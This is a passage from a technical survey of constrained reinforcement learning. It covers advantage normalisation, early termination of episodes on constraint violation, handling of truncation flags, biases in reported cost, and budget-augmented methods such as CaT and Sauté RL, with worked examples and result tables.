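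The first version divides all the signals by a shared divisor. Within one group, this doesn't distort the relative weights on the original signals, because the divisor cancels from every ratio (see the last row of the table of effective multipliers). Girgis and colleagues argue that it does distort the weights, because the divisor depends on every multiplier. Their theorem, however, gives the weights on the standardised signals, $\nu_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the sum. These weights do differ from $\nu_k$, but standardising each signal separately distorts the weights on the original signals instead. They acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian objective exactly.

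Standardising each group separately distorts an update that combines several groups, because each group has its own divisor. Suppose that all attempts in a group reach the goal and differ only in cost. The standardised combined advantage is then $-(C - \bar C)/\sigma_C$, which does not depend on the cost weight $\nu$, so a weight of 0.01 has the same effect on the update as one of 0.5. PPO code that standardises the combined advantage over a whole batch avoids this problem because it uses a single divisor.

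The experiments fit this explanation. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and incurred costs for stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. With fixed weights, standardising the sum of the advantages cut lava visits nearly to their minimum at the smallest nonzero weight tested, 0.01. Standardising the advantages separately made lava visits fall gradually as the weight increased. With learned multipliers and a limit of 1 per cent on each cost, standardising the sum kept both costs near zero even though the multipliers stayed small. Standardising separately let the costs rise towards the limit and made learning steadier across five seeds.

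In a driving benchmark, the error went in the other direction. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters planned routes and was required to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99 per cent of cases. The results on real scenes were as follows.

| Measure | Sum standardised | Each signal standardised |
|---|---|---|
| No collision at fault | 95.5% | 95.7% |
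| Stayed in drivable area | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Progress along the route | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |

In the summed version, the weight for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the weight for reward fell towards zero, yet progress kept improving at first. This could be because in some groups every planned route stayed in the drivable area, or every one left it. Reward would then be the main remaining difference between attempts, and it would enter at nearly full strength however small its weight. Separate standardising scored higher on synthetic scenes too, at 0.516 against 0.436. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, scored 0.737 on the real scenes and 0.536 on the synthetic ones, so normalisation alone doesn't determine the ranking.

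Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and constraining correctness. With the 7-billion-parameter model, standardising the advantages separately raised correctness from 73.1 to 88.7 per cent but lengthened the average answer from 120 to 257 tokens. In both the driving and the mathematics tasks, the constrained behaviour improved while the reward fell, as would happen with a larger effective multiplier.

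A signal on the scale of the standardised advantages can also dominate the update. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) shifts the standardised advantage according to whether an attempt satisfied its constraints. With a shift of 1, about one standard deviation, this binary signal outweighed differences in return and the policy collapsed. With a shift of 0.5, the update still responded to both constraint satisfaction and return. The ablations used a single random seed, so the exact threshold means little, but the failure is expected from the algebra when one signal is as large as the spread of everything else.

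## Ending the episode when a constraint is violated

A program can also enforce a constraint by ending the episode when the agent violates it, so the agent loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. An ordinary algorithm can then train on reward alone, without cost advantages or a multiplier. Locomotion benchmarks have long ended the episode when a robot falls, mainly to save training time. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, turn early termination into a general method for solving CMDPs.

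### The early terminated MDP

The construction starts from a CMDP with deterministic transitions, episodes of at most $H$ steps and a cost limit $d$. It adds the running cost $b_t = c_1 + \dots + c_t$ to the state, because the same position can be harmless or final depending on how much cost the agent has already incurred. It also adds an absorbing state, $s_e$, which the agent can never leave. As long as $b_t \le d$, transitions and rewards are those of the original problem. Once $b_t > d$, the agent moves to $s_e$, and the reward becomes the terminal reward $r_e$:

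$$r'(s_t,b_t,a_t) = \begin{cases} r(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } b_t \le d,\\ r_e & \text{if } b_t > d.\end{cases}$$

Taken literally, this formula gives the agent $r_e$ at every step it spends in $s_e$, but the paper's proof and pseudocode add $r_e$ only once, on top of the ordinary reward for the violating step.

The result is an ordinary MDP with no constraint. Sun and colleagues prove that if $r_e$ is low enough, its optimal policy is the optimal policy of the original CMDP. A policy that keeps to the limit follows the same path and earns the same return in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit at step $h$ earns its rewards up to that step plus $r_e$. The best achievable return is therefore

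$$V^*_{\text{ET}} = \max\Bigl\{\,V^*_c,\;\; \max_{\pi \text{ breaks the limit}} \sum_{t=1}^{h_\pi} r_t + r_e \Bigr\},$$

where $V^*_c$ is the best return among policies that keep to the limit. Lowering $r_e$ reduces only the second term, so at some point the first is larger. If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $r_{\max}$ is at least zero, any $r_e$ below $-H(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$ is low enough. If all rewards are negative, an early violation spares the agent later losses, and any $r_e$ below $H r_{\min}$ is low enough.

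The proof requires that at least one policy keeps to the limit and that the limit applies to every trajectory. A CMDP normally limits the average over trajectories. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy has only one trajectory, so the two limits are equivalent, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose a short route earns 10 but has a 10 per cent chance of one collision, and a long route earns 5 with no risk. An average cost limit of 0.1 allows the short route. If a collision ends the episode before the agent has earned anything, the short route is worth $9 + 0.1\,r_e$, which is less than 5 once $r_e$ falls below −40. A "low enough" terminal reward therefore makes the agent choose the long route, which isn't the solution of the CMDP.

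Sun and colleagues also argue that termination saves samples. They compare worst-case regret, the total reward an algorithm loses while learning, for deterministic problems in which the agent can never leave the unsafe states. The worst-case regret of any algorithm on the CMDP is at least $|S|/(|S| - |S_c| + 1)$ times that of the best algorithm on the terminated problem, where $|S|$ counts all states and $|S_c|$ the unsafe ones. With 40 unsafe states out of 100, the ratio is about 1.6. But the bound for the CMDP comes from a problem with a constraint so loose that every policy satisfies it, so the ratio may compare different environments, which weakens the result.

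### The penalty implied by stopping

Even with $r_e = 0$, stopping can be a severe penalty. An agent that earns 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, has about 100 in discounted reward ahead of it, and a violation forfeits about 99 of that. In general, an action that ends the episode instead of leading to state $s'$ carries a penalty of

$$\gamma V_r(s') - r_e.$$

If future rewards are negative, the first term is negative too, and the agent gains by stopping. In the maze that Sun and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 at every step until it reaches the goal, in episodes of 32 steps, so ending the episode at once avoids a loss of up to about 3. The terminal reward has to be negative enough to outweigh this gain, or an agent that hasn't yet found the goal will learn to step into the lava. Sun and colleagues set $r_e = -10$ in the mazes and $-1$ in their other tasks.

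The implied penalty also depends on how well the agent is doing. Early in training, $V_r$ is close to zero in many tasks, so the penalty is almost entirely $r_e$. Later, a violation forfeits much more future reward when the agent is in a promising position than when it is stuck in a corner. A Lagrange multiplier applies the same penalty per unit of cost in every state and is adjusted according to the cost limit, whereas the implied penalty does not depend on the limit.

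The environment's own reward on the last step also matters. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on training with a recovery policy that can intervene, lists this reward for three simulated robots. HalfCheetah gets an explicit −1, Go1 gets 0, and Ant still gets its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small control and contact costs. Adding $r_e = -1$ on Ant would do little more than cancel the bonus.

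Making every reward term non-negative is one way to stop the agent from gaining by ending the episode. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces penalties for undesired behaviour with bounded rewards for desired behaviour, so that a violation can only reduce the return. In the maze, adding 0.1 to every reward would have the same effect without changing the ranking of policies that last all 32 steps. In a task that ends when the agent reaches the goal, however, the extra reward per step could teach the agent to delay reaching it.

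In a stochastic environment, lowering $r_e$ further and further makes the agent minimise its chance of a violation, whatever this does to its return. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take this as their definition of safety and derive how low the terminal reward has to be:

$$\bar R = \min\Bigl\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Bigr\}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected episode length over all starting states and all policies that eventually end the episode. $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as actions matter less. In the paper's small example, each step gives a reward of −1, an unsafe end is one step away and the safe goal is two steps away. The bound is −2, and with a terminal reward of −1 the agent heads for the unsafe end because it is closer. If $C$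 were 0.1 and $D$ stayed at 2, the bound would be −20.

For the maze, with rewards from −0.1 to 30, $D = 32$ and $C = 1$, the formula gives a terminal reward of about −963. A value just below −3.2 is enough for this maze, but the formula gives a much lower one because it has to cover every arrangement of rewards in that range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any terminal reward above their bound leads to unsafe optimal policies. This can't hold for all reward functions. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a safe goal, an agent in a deterministic environment avoids the unsafe end even with a terminal reward of zero.

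Setting the terminal reward lower than necessary can slow learning, as larger penalties did in a gridworld with lava. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty during training, as the lowest value the agent has predicted so far minus the highest. They tested this with TRPO on a Safety Gym task that they modified so that every collision ended the episode. Plain TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, all with a terminal reward of −1, often violated the constraint, while TRPO with the estimated penalty learned to reach its goals and avoid the hazards. The two versions of TRPO without a Lagrangian differed only in the terminal reward, so −1 was evidently too weak for that task.

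*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for algorithms that also reward randomness in the policy. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, so it can't be perfectly safe. But for any tolerance $\delta > 0$ there is a finite penalty above which the optimal policy is safe to within $\delta$. Like the proposition of Sun and colleagues, the theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value for a given task.

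### Terminations and time limits in the critics' targets

The agent learns about the implied penalty through the reward critic, so the penalty depends on how the code records the end of the episode. Environments that follow the interface described in *Gymnasium* (2024) return two flags. `terminated` means the task has ended and no more reward can follow, while `truncated` means something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the episode short. The critic's target contains no future value after a termination, but after a truncation the code should bootstrap from the last state. In the paper's example, a racing car should drive for exactly the fixed number of laps if the episode terminates after them, but as if the race went on if the episode is truncated.

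Confusing a time limit with a termination can change what an agent learns. In a gridworld experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent that treated the time limit as a termination failed to learn the policy that would be best without a limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant gains from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more often than robots that fall. It describes the choice of whether to bootstrap there as "often overlooked or left undocumented".

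Setting `truncated` instead of `terminated` is a serious mistake when a constraint violation ends the episode. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward critic's target for the violating step is 1 if the code sets `terminated`. If it sets `truncated`, the target is $1 + 99 = 100$, the same as for a safe step. The episode still stops, but only $r_e$ discourages the agent from ending it.

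Sun and colleagues' pseudocode has this problem. It uses the target $r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', \tilde a)$ for every transition, including violations, and the replay buffer stores no flag that could remove the second term. Their implementation builds on the original TD3 code, which drops the future value after a termination, so the omission is probably only in the listing. Implementing the listing as printed, with $r_e = -1$ and a reward of 1 per step, would give a penalty of about 1 instead of 100. The target would also depend on predicted values for states after a violation, where the agent never collects data.

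The code that gathers on-policy data in OmniSafe (2023) handles both cases correctly, for reward and cost alike. In simplified form:

```
last_value_r = last_value_c = 0
if not terminated:
    if epoch_end: last_value_r, last_value_c = critics(obs)
    if truncated: last_value_r, last_value_c = critics(final_observation)
finish_path(last_value_r, last_value_c)
```

The stable release of OmniSafe uses the same logic. It needs the separate `final_observation` because the environment resets itself as soon as an episode ends, so `obs` already comes from the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for computing advantages, handles truncations the same way, using a continuation value that the caller must supply.

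Setting the future cost to zero after a termination is correct, since an episode that has ended can't incur more cost. But it can make a disaster look cheap. Take a walking robot with a speed limit that breaks the limit in a quarter of its steps. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, its expected discounted cost is about 25. If it falls over, the episode ends and no more cost follows, so the cost advantage of falling is about −25. With a reward of 1 per step, the reward advantage of falling is about −99, and the combined advantage is

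$$A_r - \nu A_c \approx -99 + 25\,\nu.$$

Once the multiplier $\nu$ exceeds about 4, the update makes falling more likely. With an episodic cost of 250 and a limit of 25, $\nu$ would keep rising until it reached that value. Falling early shortens the episode, which also lowers the measured episodic cost, so $\nu$ then stops rising.

This reversal can't occur if every unit of cost ends the episode. An immediate violation then has a discounted cost of 1, the maximum possible. But ending episodes still shrinks the difference between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose the policy has a 2.5 per cent chance of a violation at each step. If episodes continue after a violation, the expected discounted cost is 2.5 and the cost advantage of an immediate violation is about 0.98. If episodes end at the first violation, the expected discounted cost is about 0.72, because a violation is likely soon anyway,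 and the advantage is only 0.28.

Sun and colleagues' method avoids both problems because it has no cost critic. A program that combines termination with PPO-Lagrangian or CPO could instead add a terminal cost, the counterpart of $r_e$. Setting it to $1/(1-\gamma_c)$ would treat the agent as unsafe at every later step. The program should use it only in the critic's targets and the advantages, and leave it out of the reported cost. *SafeExplorer* assigns a cost of 1 to termination in an unhealthy state and 0 to reaching the time limit, so a fall has at least some cost.

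### Experiments with Context TD3

Termination limits what the agent can learn about. If a random policy has a 5 per cent chance of a violation at each step, its episodes last 20 steps on average, and only 19 per cent of them reach step 32. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation and illustrate it with a random agent in a small arena crossed by lines of lava. The agent wanders widely when the lava has no effect, but rarely gets far from the start when the lava ends the episode. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) cites the need for exploration as a reason to end the episode only with some probability when a less serious constraint is violated.

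Sun and colleagues keep hard termination but change the learner. Their Context TD3 adds to TD3 recurrent networks that summarise the last few states, actions and rewards for the policy and the critic. The idea comes from meta-learning, where such a summary helps an agent tell tasks apart. They treat different starting states as different tasks, and hope the agent will generalise better to states it has seldom visited.

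In the maze, the agent starts in the centre of a 16 × 16 square and observes only its coordinates. The goal is in the middle of the right edge, and the agent earns a reward of 30 for every step it spends there. It must never touch the lava. The number of successes was as follows.

| Algorithm | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
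| Context TD3 with termination | 10/10 | 8/10 |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten attempts each. But the winning method, unlike CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, ends episodes, uses recurrent networks and learns off-policy. The maze runs lasted about 100,000 steps. With batches of 1,000 steps, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian updated their policies on only about 100 batches, while TD3 can reuse its stored data after every step. If the plain TD3 in the first row also trained with termination, termination alone did no better than the constrained algorithms.

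Another experiment suggests that the recurrent networks mattered a lot. When every episode began at the same point, Context TD3 did much better than plain TD3 on the same task, which fits the explanation that Context TD3 generalises better from a limited set of states. A later workshop paper, *Constrained MDPs can be Solved by Eearly-Termination with Recurrent Models*, again pairs termination with a new off-policy learner.

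On three navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues simplified the method by ending the episode at the first unit of cost, whatever the limit. The nominal limits were 25 for a Safety Gym task with the Point robot, 50 for the same task with the Car and 0.1 for PointGather, the CPO paper's task with apples and bombs. A limit of 0.1 allows an average of one bomb in ten episodes. If the limit applied to each trajectory, as in the theory, it would allow no bombs, because hitting one adds a cost of 1.

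Context TD3 ended with the best combination of high reward and low cost on all three. On the Car task, stopping at the first violation also gave higher reward and lower cost than a version that kept the full limit and observed the remaining budget and time. The higher reward is surprising, because any behavior allowed under the stricter rule is also allowed under the full limit. A plausible reason is that stopping at the first violation made the problem easier to learn within the available training. The Safety Gym runs lasted one million steps, a tenth of what Ray and colleagues gave their Point and Car robots, so CPO and PPO-Lagrangian may not have had time to settle either.

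In theory, the optimal policy should stop changing once $r_e$ is below the threshold, but in the ablation on the navigation tasks, lower values of $r_e$ led to lower cost and lower reward with both TD3 and Context TD3. The terminal reward therefore behaved like a fixed penalty weight, so it had the tuning problem that a learned multiplier avoids. *CSPO* (2026) adds that penalty methods often need large coefficients, which can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious. Randomly placed obstacles may also contribute to the drop in cost and reward, since an agent that can't rule out a collision keeps gaining from extra caution as $r_e$ falls.

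The cleanest test of termination compared the same learners with and without it on three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. TD3 and Context TD3 both learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, and neither did when the episode continued. Sun and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright during training, so longer episodes didn't automatically earn more reward. A fallen robot produces many similar steps that teach the learner little about walking, and termination keeps them out of the data. The result shows that termination can speed up learning, but not how well it works when the constraint conflicts with the reward, because the best policy in these tasks doesn't fall anyway.

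Stopping at the first violation can also make a task impossible. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts inside a ring of forbidden ground, with a goal outside and a cost limit of 1, which allows it to cross the ring once. If the crossing ends the episode, the agent never gets outside and can't learn to reach the goal. In such a task, the program has to keep the real limit and let the agent observe how much of it remains.

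### Episode length, measured cost and measured return

OmniSafe uses early termination with ordinary learners, so its comparison doesn't involve recurrent networks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results after ten million steps with a cost limit of 25. CPO builds on TRPO, so TRPO with early termination is its closest counterpart.

| Task | TRPO with termination: return | Cost | CPO: return | Cost |
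|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,053 | 0.40 | 3,099 | 14.12 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,332 | 0.00 | 6,465 | 0.18 |
| Car, goals, level 1 | 22.09 | 17.97 | 25.52 | 43.32 |
| Point, goals, level 2 | 8.62 | 25.00 | 2.50 | 40.84 |
| Car, buttons, level 2 | 5.07 | 25.00 | 0.17 | 48.56 |

On the first two tasks, cost stayed so far below 25 that termination must have been rare, so episodes were about as long as CPO's and the comparison is fair. TRPO with termination achieved about 98 per cent of CPO's return and incurred less cost, which is good evidence that termination can work without a special learning algorithm.

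The last two rows report a cost of 25.00 with a spread of 0.00. PPO with termination has the same figure on five of the eight navigation tasks, as does TRPO. Evidently, every episode used up its cost allowance and the program then stopped it. The figure results from this stopping rule and would be the same for a reckless policy and a merely imperfect one. An agent that reached 25 after 100 steps would incur about 250 over a full episode at the same rate, while one that reached it after 950 steps would incur about 26. The table doesn't give episode lengths, so a reader can't tell which is closer to the truth.

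The effect is easy to calculate for a policy with a constant chance $p$ of one unit of cost at each step and a reward of 1 per step. In a full episode of $T$ steps, its expected cost is $pT$ and its return is $T$. If the first violation ends the episode, the expected length and cost are

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

For $T = 1000$, the same four policies give these results with and without termination.

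| Chance of a violation per step | Cost, full episode | Cost, with termination | Return, full episode | Return, with termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 952 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.63 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 10 |

With a 1 per cent chance of violation per step, termination reduces the measured cost from 10 to 1 and the return from 1,000 to 100, although the policy is the same. Differences in safety then affect the return instead of the measured cost. The last two policies have the same measured cost, although one violates the constraint ten times as often. Cost per step is $\mathbb{E}[C]/\mathbb{E}[L] = p$ in every case, so over ten million training steps the 1 per cent policy has about 100,000 violations with or without termination.

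A Lagrange multiplier that responds to episodic cost has the same problem. If the first violation ends the episode, the measured cost can't exceed 1. With a limit of 25, $\nu$ then falls to zero and stays there, and only the termination restrains the agent. The limit has an effect only if it is below 1, in which case it bounds the probability that an episode contains a violation. The critic in Recovery RL predicts this probability when its discount factor is 1.

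The simplest correction is to keep termination in training if desired, but evaluate all final policies without it, in the same environment and for the same number of steps. A full-length evaluation may reveal worse behaviour than the training cost per step suggests, because the agent has no experience of what to do after a violation. Suppose it enters a hazard after 100 steps on average and then takes 50 steps to leave, at one unit of cost per step. The episodic cost logged in training is 1, and multiplying the cost per step by 1,000 gives 10, but the cost of a full 1,000-step episode is about 333.

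Cost per step is also misleading when the danger comes late in an episode. Suppose a policy has no risk in the first 50 steps and a 2 per cent chance of a violation at each step after that, and each violation costs one unit. Without termination, a 1,000-step episode has an average cost of 0.019 per step. With termination, episodes last about 100 steps on average and end with one violation, so the cost per step is about 0.01. The figure is lower because termination removes most of the dangerous part of the episode from the data.

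Anyone who reports cost per step should divide total cost by total steps, because averaging the ratios of individual episodes gives short episodes too much weight. For the policy with a 1 per cent chance of violating the constraint at each step, that average is about 0.047 instead of 0.01.

Episodes cut off by the end of a batch can bias the figures further. OmniSafe's adapter logs an episode's return, cost and length only if the episode terminated or reached its time limit, and it resets the environments before each new batch. If each parallel environment contributes 500 steps per batch and the time limit is 1,000, an episode without a violation is never logged. If episodes also end at the first violation, the logged episodic cost is exactly 1, however rarely the agent violates the constraint. Making each environment's share of the batch much longer than the time limit keeps this bias small.

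Some violations force the episode to end, for example when a real robot breaks. Evaluation episodes then can't all run to full length, so the useful figures are the share of episodes that end in a violation, the average episode length, and the return both per step and per episode. A plot of the share of episodes still running at each step also shows whether failures come at the start, at a particular obstacle or at a steady rate, which can't be seen from the averages.

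## Softer alternatives to ending the episode

Ending the episode takes away all of an agent's future reward, whether a motor has slightly exceeded its torque limit or the robot has fallen on its back. Several softer methods still train the agent with an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm. They remove only part of the future reward, show the agent how much cost it may still incur, or have a backup controller step in before a violation.

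### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, make the loss of future reward depend on the size of the violation. They used their method, Constraints as Terminations, to train walking controllers with PPO under more than 60 constraints, including a torque limit for every joint. At each step, the program does the following:

1. For each constraint $i$, it computes the violation size $v_i$, which is the amount by which the measured quantity exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't.
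2. It divides $v_i$ by $m_i$, a running maximum of recent violations of that constraint, and caps the result at 1.
3. It multiplies this by $p_i$, the highest termination probability allowed for that constraint, and takes the largest value over all constraints as $\delta$.
4. It multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$ and stores $\delta$ where PPO code normally stores the `done` flag.

In symbols,

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i \min\Bigl(\frac{v_i}{m_i},\,1\Bigr), \qquad m_i \leftarrow \tau m_i + (1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}} v_i,$$

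where $\tau$ sets how slowly the running maximum changes. The simulated robot carries on as if nothing had happened. Only the critic's target changes, from $r + \gamma V(s')$ to

$$(1-\delta)\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr).$$

Suppose one joint applies a torque of 3.6 newton metres against a limit of 3, while another turns at 20 radians per second against a limit of 16. The violations are 0.6 and 4. If the running maxima are 2 and 8 and both constraints have $p_i = 0.25$, the torque gives $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$ and the speed gives $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. $\delta$ is the larger of the two, 0.125. With a reward of 1, $V(s') = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target falls from 50.5 to 44.2. Ending the episode at random with probability 0.125, before the agent collects the reward, would give the same average target, but scaling avoids the noise of individual samples being either 0 or 50.5.

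If the faster joint slows to 18 radians per second, $\delta$ drops to 0.075 and the target rises to 46.7, so the agent learns that the smaller violation is better. A hard stop would give a target of zero in both cases. Slowing the joint further has no effect until the torque also falls, because $\delta$ depends only on the worst constraint at that step.

The running maximum makes the method stricter as the agent improves. Once $m_i$ for torque has fallen from 2 to 0.6, the same excess of 0.6 gives the full 0.25. This keeps the signal strong when violations become small, much as standardising cost advantages does. It has a similar weakness, because an excess of 0.01 gets the maximum penalty if the worst recent excess is also 0.01. A single extreme value also affects every other sample, because $m_i$ is updated with the largest violation in a batch of about 98,000 samples (4,096 simulated robots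 with 24 steps each). Chane-Sane and colleagues found training slightly less stable when they used the batch maximum without the moving average.

In the target, the method in effect replaces the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\delta)$, which depends on the state and action. An agent that earns 1 per step has a value of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ if it never violates a constraint. At a constant $\delta$ of 0.05 its value is 16, and at 0.25 it is 2.9. Even a small termination probability therefore reduces the value sharply if the violation persists. As with a hard stop, the penalty works only if future reward is positive, which is why the method assumes non-negative rewards.

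The code has to accept fractions in the `done` field. A program that converts this field to a Boolean treats every positive $\delta$ as a full termination, and one that converts it to an integer ignores every $\delta$ below 1. Chane-Sane and colleagues modified their PPO library for this reason.

They motivate the method with a limit on the probability of a violation, but the objective that the program optimises doesn't include that limit. The program doesn't raise $p_i$ when violations are too frequent or lower it when they are rare. In practice, $p_i$ is a penalty weight that the user chooses. It was 1 for collisions of the base or knees and for excessive foot forces. For all other constraints, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training to let the robot explore first.

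### Comparisons on a four-legged robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on Solo-12, a light robot with 12 joints. The first comparison was in simulation on flat ground, with four random seeds and 2,000 training epochs. The last column gives the share of time that at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

| Method | Sum of rewards | Torque violations |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 ± 5.8 | 0.5% |
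| N-P3O | 593.2 ± 49.5 | 8% |
| Hard stop at any violation | 0 | – |
| CaT with every $p_i = 1$ | 0 | – |

The hard stop probably failed because an untrained robot violates at least one of the 60 constraints at almost every step. Every target is then zero, so no action looks better than another. This experiment is a fair test of the stopping rule, but it doesn't test Sun and colleagues' full method, which also uses recurrent networks and learns off-policy.

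The last row is more surprising because this version still grades violations by size. With so many constraints, at least one is often near its running maximum, which would put $\delta$ close to 1. So besides grading, the robot needed a cap well below 1 on most constraints.

The comparison with N-P3O is weaker evidence. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote their own version of N-P3O, and they grouped similar constraints and turned two foot-contact constraints into rewards because it otherwise struggled to converge. They report violations only for torque. Lee and colleagues had found N-P3O easy to tune on a different robot, so the gap could partly reflect the tuning.

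The real robot then had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. The controller succeeded in 79.4 per cent of 160 attempts and exceeded its torque limits 0.5 per cent of the time. A second version, which expressed the walking task itself as a constraint on the error in following speed commands, succeeded in 90.6 per cent of attempts but exceeded the limits 1.7 per cent of the time. These trials show that the controllers work outside simulation, but they don't compare the method with other constrained algorithms.

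### A cost budget in the observation

The termination probability in CaT depends only on the current step, so the agent has no total to stay within. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, instead give the agent a budget for the episode and add the unspent share, $z$, to its observation:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_c}, \qquad r'_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

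With $d = 25$ and $\gamma_c = 1$, an agent that has incurred 10 units of cost observes $z = 0.6$. If it overspends, it receives the penalty $-n$ at every remaining step. Sun and colleagues' early terminated MDP also tracks the running cost but ends the episode when the agent overspends.

Dividing by $\gamma_c$ makes an unspent budget grow. At $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a budget of 25 would grow to 68 after 100 steps without cost. Sootla and colleagues avoid this by using $\gamma_c = 1$ in all their experiments with the method, so the budget applies to the same undiscounted cost that they report. Their baselines use 0.99 by default.

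The constraint applies to every episode, whereas a CMDP limits the average cost. As $n$ approaches infinity, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem in which the agent must stay within budget with probability 1. A finite $n$ only approximates this. On a double-pendulum balancing task with a budget of 40, $n$ hardly affected cost. For six values of $n$ from 0 to 100,000, the mean cost was between 37.6 and 38.4, and the 95th percentile was always below 40. The return varied more, from 71.7 to 84.0. Even $n = 0$ worked, because the agent normally earned a positive reward at each step and lost it after overspending.

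The method needs no change to the learning algorithm, because a wrapper around the environment computes $z$ and replaces the reward. Sootla and colleagues combined it with PPO, TRPO, SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment. The following TRPO results come from training data on two tasks, a robot arm with a budget of 10 and a navigation task with a budget of 20.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
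|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | TRPO, unconstrained | −60.85 | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| Arm | TRPO-Lagrangian | −61.15 | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Arm | CPO | −60.88 | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
| Arm | Sauté TRPO | −61.35 | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |
| Navigation | TRPO, unconstrained | 2.89 | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 |
| Navigation | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 |
| Navigation | CPO | 2.93 | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 |
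| Navigation | Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the navigation task, unconstrained TRPO already had an average cost below 20, so TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO had almost nothing to correct, and their policies look much like the unconstrained one. Sauté TRPO had to keep the cost of every episode below 20. This apparently ruled out crossing the hazard, since episodes with a crossing seem to have a cost of about 52. The comparison shows how different a limit on average cost is from a limit on every episode, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm better enforces a given constraint.

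Sootla and colleagues describe several of their policies as safe with probability 1, based on five seeds with 100 test episodes each. If 500 independent episodes contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

In an ablation that removed $z$ from the agent's observations, the double-pendulum policy left much of its budget unused and performed markedly worse. The observations no longer showed whether 2 units of budget remained or 30, so the policy had to act as if few remained. Removing $z$ did little harm on a single pendulum that always started from nearly the same position, presumably because the pendulum's state already indicated roughly how much cost the agent had incurred.

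Because the policy observes the budget, the user can also change it after training, whereas a Lagrangian policy normally needs further training if the limit changes. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those values, apart from some episodes over the limit. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode reduced these violations. Sootla and colleagues didn't test several constraints at once, and their method doesn't prevent violations during training. A fixed budget is also hard to apply to a task that never ends. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses an augmented state for such tasks.

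### Penalising only the episodes that exceed the budget

Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, also add the accumulated cost to the state, but their penalty grows with the amount of cost. Nothing happens while the total stays within $d$. At the step that exceeds the limit, the program subtracts $\kappa$ times the whole cost so far, and after that it subtracts $\kappa$ times each new cost. If $C$ is the total cost of the episode, the agent maximises

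$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,\mathbf{1}\{C > d\}\bigr].$$

With $d = 25$, an episode with cost 25 has no penalty, and one with cost 26 has a penalty of $26\kappa$. Under a Lagrangian method, the penalties would be $25\nu$ and $26\nu$.

The penalty determines which constraint the method enforces. Jiang and colleagues prove that above a certain $\kappa$, the optimal policy satisfies the limit on average cost. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the limit applies to every episode. If the program penalizes only the excess $C - d$, the method instead limits the average excess.

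The threshold for the average constraint is

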